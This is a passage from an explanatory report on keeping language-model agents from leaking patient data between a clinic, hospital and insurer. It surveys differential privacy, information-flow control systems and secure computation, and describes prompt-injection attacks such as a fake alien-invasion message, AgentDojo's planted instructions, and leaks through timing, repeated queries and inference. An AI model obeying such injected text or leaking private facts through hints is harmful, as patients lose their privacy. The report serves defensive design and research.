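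The proof requires every disclosure that depends on the memory to pass through a trusted program, and small gaps in that arrangement can seriously weaken the protection. In one test, Kim and colleagues let an observer see the program's internal score for the best view. A classifier could then tell the two memories apart almost perfectly, scoring 0.976, although the replies were as private as before. In another, the program counted the privacy loss from only one of the attributes that a choice could reveal, so it recorded a loss of 2 when the real loss was 4. The proof also excludes searches whose results depend on what the memory contains, as when an agent searches its notes by topic.

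An ordinary agent doesn't have to send every disclosure through such a program. An agent with email, a calendar and a web browser can disclose something through any of them, and even the timing of its actions can reveal information. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) gives the example of an agent that edits a calendar event immediately after reading a confidential email, which lets an observer guess what the email was about. The clinic could take away every tool except one guarded channel, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues consider free-form communication essential to agents' ability to take on new tasks.

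A counterpart that chooses the questions can also ask for whichever calculation leaks the most. If an agent holds a value between 1 and 100 and adds fresh noise to each answer, asking for 1 divided by the value can cause the hundredfold privacy loss that Anshumaan and colleagues warn about.

Ordinary filters have trouble here too. *PrivacyFlow* argues that a filter on outgoing text can't assess a message without considering what the recipient already knows, and that a check made before the agent starts can't account for what the agent will later gather and combine. A clinic might use several protections at once, such as access rules for the record, DP for some answers and a filter on messages. According to *Agents That Know Too Much*, nobody yet has a way to combine such different guarantees into one that covers the whole task.

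### Where one secret ends

Neighbouring inputs are easy to define in a table with one row per patient, but much harder in text. In an example from Brown and colleagues, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Deleting all her messages would still leave Bob's question about custody of her children and his message telling Charlie the news.

Brown and colleagues suggest that people would want "secret-level" DP, in which adding or removing one secret hardly changes the output. But this would require knowing exactly where each secret begins and ends, and DP is attractive partly because it's supposed to make such judgments unnecessary.

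The problem is worse for agents because an agent produces part of its own context. Suppose the clinic's agent reads that a patient takes sertraline, looks up whether the drug is safe with an anaesthetic, and saves a note. If the patient had never had depression, the record wouldn't mention the drug, and the agent wouldn't have searched or saved a note. Deleting the word "depression" from the context therefore doesn't produce the context of a patient without depression. The right comparison is with everything the agent would have read and done for such a patient, and nobody can mark that in a document in advance.

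Measurements confirm that facts spread well beyond the words that state them. *InferPriv* (2026) tested five leading models as assistants that use personal information about a user when communicating with other people. With instructions to protect privacy, three of them almost never stated a private fact outright, but recipients could often work it out:

| Model | Stated outright | Among the recipient's top three guesses | Recipient's first guess |
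|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Under 1% | 25.2% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Under 1% | 16.3% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Under 1% | 16.2% | 14.6% |

Some of the correct guesses may have been lucky, though most came on the first try. A DP guarantee that covered only explicit mentions of a fact would do nothing about the clues that recipients used here.

### Cooperation that needs only totals

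Some cooperation doesn't require details about any individual, and DP works as intended in those cases. Suppose agents for several clinics vote on whether an insurer has become slower to approve operations. One vote changes the count by 1, so at ε = 1 a trusted counter adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1. The noise reverses the result about 0.002% of the time if 1,000 clinics split 510 to 490, but 30% of the time if three clinics split two to one.

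Average consensus lets agents compute an average without a trusted counter. *Differentially Private Average Consensus* (Tallapragada, Nozari and Cortés, 2015) studies networks of agents that each hold one number. These agents follow simple formulas, as sensors or robots might, and don't use language models. Each agent repeatedly moves its number towards those its neighbours report, until all agree on the average. The method has to protect every agent's starting number from an eavesdropper who hears all the messages.

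They prove that the agents can't reach the exact average under DP. If one starting number changes by an amount *r*, the true average changes by *r*/*n*. Agents that always reached the exact average would therefore let an observer distinguish the two cases with certainty, which no finite ε permits. The best version of their algorithm adds Laplace noise to each starting number once and then averages as usual. When every agent uses the same ε, the final answer has a standard deviation of

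√2 · *r* / (ε√*n*),

where *r* is now the largest change that the guarantee covers.

For a simulation with 50 agents, *r* = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a standard deviation of 2. The starting numbers were centred on 50, so the typical error was about 4%. Over a million runs, the results formed a bell curve around the true average.

The guarantee is weaker than the low ε and small error suggest, because ε = 0.1 applies only to a change of one point. For a change of 100 points, the same noise gives ε = 10. Hiding any score from 0 to 100 at ε = 1 would raise the error's standard deviation to 20 with 50 agents, or 4.5 with 1,000. A trusted program averaging the same 1,000 scores would need noise with a standard deviation of only 0.14. A large enough group can tolerate the extra noise needed to do without a trusted party, but for three organisations the standard deviation would be 82 on a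 100-point scale.

*Differential Privacy on Affine Manifolds* (2026) finds that the trade-off is unavoidable in average consensus, but shows how to get the smallest ε for any required accuracy. *Differentially Private Consensus for Time-Delay Multi-agent Systems* (2026) extends private consensus to networks where messages arrive late. Noise added once at the start is no longer enough if the agents' numbers keep changing, as Tallapragada and colleagues point out, so duration is a problem here too.

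Private consensus avoids most of the other difficulties because the agents cooperate in such a limited way. Every agent is allowed to know the average, each agent's number is an obvious unit to protect, and a fixed formula produces every message. Language-model agents could use the same approach for shared statistics, as long as a program sends the numbers and the model can't add text.

### The same trouble with training text

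Brown and colleagues described problems with permission and the unit of protection in training data, so these problems are not unique to agents. They found an email in which an employee of the energy company Enron sent his wife's Social Security number to a colleague to set up her insurance. Removing everything the wife had written would have left the number in place. They also mention the Panama Papers, leaked financial documents that more than 300 journalists discussed in secret for a year. If a model trained on their emails had a guarantee of ε = 0.1 per journalist, the bound for a secret that 300 of them wrote about would be ε = 30.

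Training can share the other difficulties. A hospital that retrains its model every year on the same patients' data uses more of its privacy budget each time. In federated learning, a malicious server can choose what to send participants so that their updates reveal more. Training therefore differs most from agents when the data is tidy, such as a table of test results used once, and less when a model is trained repeatedly on people's messages.

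But developers can avoid private data when training a model, whereas agents need it for their tasks. Brown and colleagues recommend training language models only on text that people meant to be public. A clinic could get a useful model that way, but its agent would still have to open a patient's private record to ask an insurer to approve an operation. Brown and colleagues also see promise in adapting a model to one user's private data, provided that only that user's device or account uses the adapted model. An agent breaks that condition as soon as it sends a message to another organisation.

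## What can keep agents' information apart, and where do the two methods fit?

Unlike training with differential privacy (DP) or federated learning (FL), several other methods control what an agent reads or sends while it works. These methods all depend on someone deciding correctly what each recipient may know. DP and FL are still useful alongside them for computing statistics about many patients and for training a shared model.

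### Choosing the data before contact

An agent can't disclose a fact it never received. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system built on this principle at Google, which uses two language models. One, the minimiser, reads the user's request and data and picks the fields the task needs. The other talks to the outside party and receives only those fields. The minimiser never receives anything the outside party writes, so even a very persuasive message can extract only the fields already picked.

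The tests used synthetic profiles with 26 fields each and tasks such as booking a doctor's appointment. In one attack, the outside party claims that aliens have invaded and will attack Earth unless the agent reveals the user's details. An ordinary agent running on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the private data under normal questioning but only 45% under attack. With the minimiser, the agent protected 97%.

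The minimiser is a language model, so it isn't guaranteed to pick the right fields. It can pick too few, for instance when a doctor needs to know about a patient's lifestyle but the request didn't mention it. The agent then refers the question to the user. A clinic could replace much of the minimiser with a fixed program, because every booking needs the same few fields. Long clinical notes are harder, and the tests didn't include any.

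*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a newer system that lets an agent read private records but checks what it sends. Ordinary code intercepts every attempt to write or share something. If the user hasn't already approved the recipient, a separate language model compares the message with the protected records and labels it "safe" or "blocked". This model never sees the conversation, so the recipient can't persuade it to approve a message. Across the tests, between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items leaked. Agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative defence.

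However, none of those harmless tasks required sensitive information, so they reveal little about the clinic's problem of sending part of a record and withholding the rest. FlowSeal's permissions also apply to whole records. If one record contains both the knee diagnosis and the depression, permission to send it covers both, so the clinic would have to split the record first.

### Labels that limit who may receive a message

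Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and passes the label on to everything derived from it. The label can be a list of permitted readers. When a message draws on several sources, only someone on every source's list may receive it:

readers(message) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ …

Before the agent sends anything, ordinary code checks that the recipient is on the resulting list. For the clinic, the lists would combine like this:

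| What the message draws on | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Procedure | Clinic, hospital, insurer |
| Procedure and knee diagnosis | Clinic, insurer |
| Procedure, knee diagnosis and treatment for depression | Clinic |

The message in the last row can't leave the clinic, even if its text never mentions depression. The code can't detect which parts of the context influenced a language model's words, so it treats every part as an influence, and an agent that has read the whole file can't write to anyone.

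*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that reduces this problem by hiding data from the agent. When a tool returns data that would make the agent's label stricter, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name. The agent can then have the contents inserted into a form without reading them. If it needs to know something about the contents, it can ask an isolated model that has no tools, and can limit the answer to yes or no. FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted, so that text from a stranger can't trigger an important action.

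Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues also published in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any outside data.
2. A quarantined model reads the outside data but can't change the program.
3. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it.
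4. The software that runs the program checks those records against a policy before every tool call.

The price is that the plan can't adapt to what the agent finds out along the way.

Costa and colleagues prove that their design has a property called explicit secrecy, which rules out copying secret data, directly or through intermediate steps, into a message for someone who isn't allowed to have it. It doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. Suppose the clinic's agent requests an extra appointment with an anaesthetist only for patients who take antidepressants. The request might contain only permitted fields, but the hospital could still work out that the patient takes antidepressants. Noninterference, a stricter property, would prevent this, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because the agent could do almost nothing visible to outsiders after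 reading a secret.

Leaks of this kind can be large and, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out, efficient. In an example from Tallam and Miller's *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a program contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number, so the website's log reveals the number. Response times and error messages can leak secrets in similar ways.

### What the checks cost

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and workplace-chat (Slack) tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its checks switched on. The ordinary agent completed 93.3% of the Slack tasks, but only 20.0% after the researchers added labels and checks to it. FIDES completed 47.6% with the same checks, so hiding data recovered part of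 the loss.

The table compares three systems with their own checks switched off and on.

| System | Tasks | Completed without checks | Completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Slack | 63.8% | 47.6% |
| CaMeL | Slack | 62–81% | 19–29% |
| SPA | All of AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% |

SPA, Girrens and Wang's own system, keeps labels on saved data, so a fact the agent stores on Monday has the same restrictions on Tuesday. They attribute most of its lost tasks to the rule that untrusted data can't drive important actions.

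The CaMeL figures come from *Language-Based Agent Control*, in which Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) compared CaMeL with their own system, using four recent models. Their system completed 38% to 48% of the tasks with its checks on. Others report better results for CaMeL. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe its task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, and Tallam and Miller put its completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%. Zhou and colleagues used only the 21 Slack tasks, which depend heavily on outside text, so their figures probably overstate the loss in task performance for other work.

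In Zhou and colleagues' main test, every model resisted all 105 attacks even without checks, so the test measured the checks' drawbacks but couldn't show whether they prevent attacks. They then forced parts of their own system to obey the planted instructions. Up to 42% of the attacks succeeded without checks, and none succeeded with them. The checks are therefore most useful when an attacker gets past the model's own resistance.

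A more serious limitation for the clinic is that these tests concern hijacked agents, not careless ones. Costa and colleagues hid untrusted data from the agent, but never hid data because it was private. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use the same policies in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* and explain that a tool may send private data to anyone if no untrusted text influenced the decision. Under that rule, an agent that had read only the clinic's own files could send the insurer the entire record. The clinic would need to enforce the lists of readers every time, which would probably block more messages than were blocked in these tests.

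*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) addresses disclosure more directly with GAAP, a system that tracks each private item separately. The first time an item would reach a new recipient, GAAP prompts the user for a decision and stores the answer. It also logs past disclosures. If an airline already has the user's passport number, GAAP treats any later message from the airline as possibly containing it, and checks before the agent forwards that message to a friend. GAAP blocked every disclosure attack in the tests and lowered task success by up to 10%. Its protection doesn't depend on the model behaving well, but it does require correct descriptions of who can see what each tool sends, which for an email includes the email provider as well as the addressee.

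### Why something has to release information

Labels only get stricter unless there is a way to relax them. If an agent with a memory reads a psychiatric note in the morning, everything it writes that afternoon inherits the note's restrictions. Security researchers call this label creep. In the extreme case, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion, every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

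Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated, without language models, how labels spread through groups of agents. Each task had 20 tool calls shared among five agents. When four of the calls introduced sensitive data, the share of restricted calls was higher than with direct links between the agents that needed to communicate, by about five percentage points when everything went through a central coordinator and about three when the agents were connected in a ring.

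Giving the sensitive tools to a few particular agents helped keep those tools' labels from spreading, and so did dividing the work among more agents. But more agents need more links, and someone has to monitor them all. Five agents that can all contact one another have 10 links, and 20 agents have 190. Gregory and colleagues conclude that no arrangement prevents label creep completely, so a system also needs a trusted step that can relax a label, known as declassification.

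A person can approve each disclosure. Kolluri and colleagues' system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and plans its work to need fewer approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. Prudentia lets a user declare a whole untrusted document safe but has no equivalent for private data. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left this out because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation, and they prefer to have a person approve each one. They also warn that people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking.

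Software can make some of these decisions. FlowSeal uses a language model to make them, so the model's mistakes become leaks. FIDES can treat a yes-or-no answer as less risky than free text, since it carries at most one bit. That works well for "Did physiotherapy fail?" but badly for "Has the patient been treated for depression?", because a yes or no is enough to reveal the whole secret. *MNC* (2026) describes a release step for messages between agents that selects only the disclosures the task needs, based on a defined list of what the receiving application accepts. *SafeFlow* (2026) describes labels that follow data through a group of agents, and a release rule that allows a risky action only if it meets several conditions at once.

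Approvals can also be narrow. In *Agent libOS* (2026), an approval to release information is valid once, for one exact text and one recipient, so an agent can't reuse it for a longer message. The system can't control what the recipient does after delivery.

Formal guarantees for these systems cover everything up to the release. If the clinic's employee approves a sentence that hints at depression, the insurer learns the secret even though the labels worked correctly.

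### Computing a joint answer without sharing the inputs

Secure multi-party computation lets two organisations jointly calculate an answer that depends on data neither wants to show the other. Each learns the result and nothing else about the other's input. Suppose the clinic had 12 requests refused last month and the hospital had 30, and their agents want the total. As with secure aggregation, the agents keep only the last two digits of every sum.

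1. The clinic splits 12 into two random-looking pieces, 57 and 55, which add up to 112. It keeps 57 and sends 55.
2. The hospital splits 30 into 49 and 81, which add up to 130. It keeps 49 and sends 81.
3. The clinic adds the pieces it holds, 57 and 81, and gets 38. The hospital adds 49 and 55 and gets 4.
4. They exchange these results and add them to get 42.

The piece that each side receives in the first two steps could have come from any number, so the method hides everything except the total. But the clinic knows its own number, so it subtracts 12 from the total of 42 and learns that the hospital had 30 refusals. No protocol can prevent this, because the total and one input determine the other input.

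A narrower result reveals less. The clinic and the insurer could compute whether a patient's pain score meets the insurer's confidential threshold, so that the insurer sees only "yes" or "no". But if the insurer can repeat the calculation with thresholds of its choice, it can find any whole-number score from 0 to 100 in seven tries by halving the range each time. So the parties have to agree on which calculations to run and how often. They also have to trust each other's inputs, since the protocol can't verify that the clinic entered the true score. These protocols are also much slower than ordinary computing, so they suit short formulas better than large language models.

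Trusted hardware is faster. A processor sets aside a protected area of memory that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read, and issues a signed statement identifying the program running there. The clinic and the insurer could each check that statement, send in the record and the approval rules, and receive only the decision. This would partly solve the problem of finding an operator all the organisations trust, though they would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead. Attackers have also found ways around the protection. Tallam and Miller mention attacks on Intel's SGX, a well-known version, that inferred secrets from programs' patterns of memory use.

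The hardware doesn't filter what the program sends out. If the program is a language model that writes to the insurer, the letter can still mention the depression.

### Where DP and FL fit

DP can limit what a jointly computed result reveals about any one patient. Suppose the three organisations want to know how often a refused request delays surgery. Secure computation or trusted hardware can count the cases without any organisation seeing the others' records, and can add DP's noise before anyone sees the count.

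Google described a system of this type in October 2025 for its Recorder app. Phones send encrypted transcripts to trusted hardware, where a language model sorts them by topic, and only differentially private counts leave it. Because the output is statistics, the design suits questions about many users but couldn't carry a message about a single user.

FL is useful when the organisations want to improve their agents without pooling their records. For example, they could jointly train a model to recognise which requests lack evidence. Each organisation should also train with DP to protect its own patients, and the finished model would still need controls at run time.

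### A design for the clinic, the hospital and the insurer

The clinic first divides the patient's file into fields and notes and lists who may read each one. It then treats each flow of information separately.

| Flow | Method | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Booking request to the hospital | A program fills in a form with the name, times and procedure | The procedure suggests the diagnosis |
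| Approval request to the insurer | The agent receives only permitted fields, code checks the labels, and a person approves any free text | Approved text may hint at something else |
| Replies from the hospital and the insurer | An agent without access to the full file reads them | A plausible request may persuade the person who handles exceptions |
| Test against the insurer's confidential criteria | Secure computation or trusted hardware, with a limit on questions | Each answer reveals a little more |
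| Statistics about many patients | DP, with one privacy account for all three organisations | Whoever keeps the account learns who holds records on the same patient |
| Training a shared model | FL, with DP training at each organisation | Privacy losses add up for patients known to all three |
| Memory, logs and servers | Labels on stored data and a separate cache for each organisation | Timing can still reveal activity |

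HL7's guide can help the clinic decide what the insurer may read, and NIST's guidelines can help it judge the DP guarantees.

Most bookings would need no human attention, because the form contains only the permitted fields. Dealing with the insurer is harder. Suppose it replies that it needs the patient's "full treatment history". The agent that reads this reply has only the fields for the approval request, so it can't comply even if the wording persuades it. It passes the question to an employee, who checks the insurer's published policy and finds that the insurer requires information only about knee treatments that failed.

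That information is in the doctor's notes, which also record that depression interrupted the patient's physiotherapy. An isolated model reads the notes and drafts one sentence: "Six weeks of physiotherapy and two injections did not relieve the pain." Because the notes mention the depression, the sentence's label lets only the clinic read it. The employee checks the sentence and releases that exact text, once, to the insurer.

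If the draft had said that the patient stopped physiotherapy "for personal reasons", the employee might have approved it without noticing the hint, and no later check would have caught it. The insurer can also keep the sentence and compare it with pharmacy claims it already holds. The clinic's software cannot prevent this, so the patient has to rely on contracts and the law.
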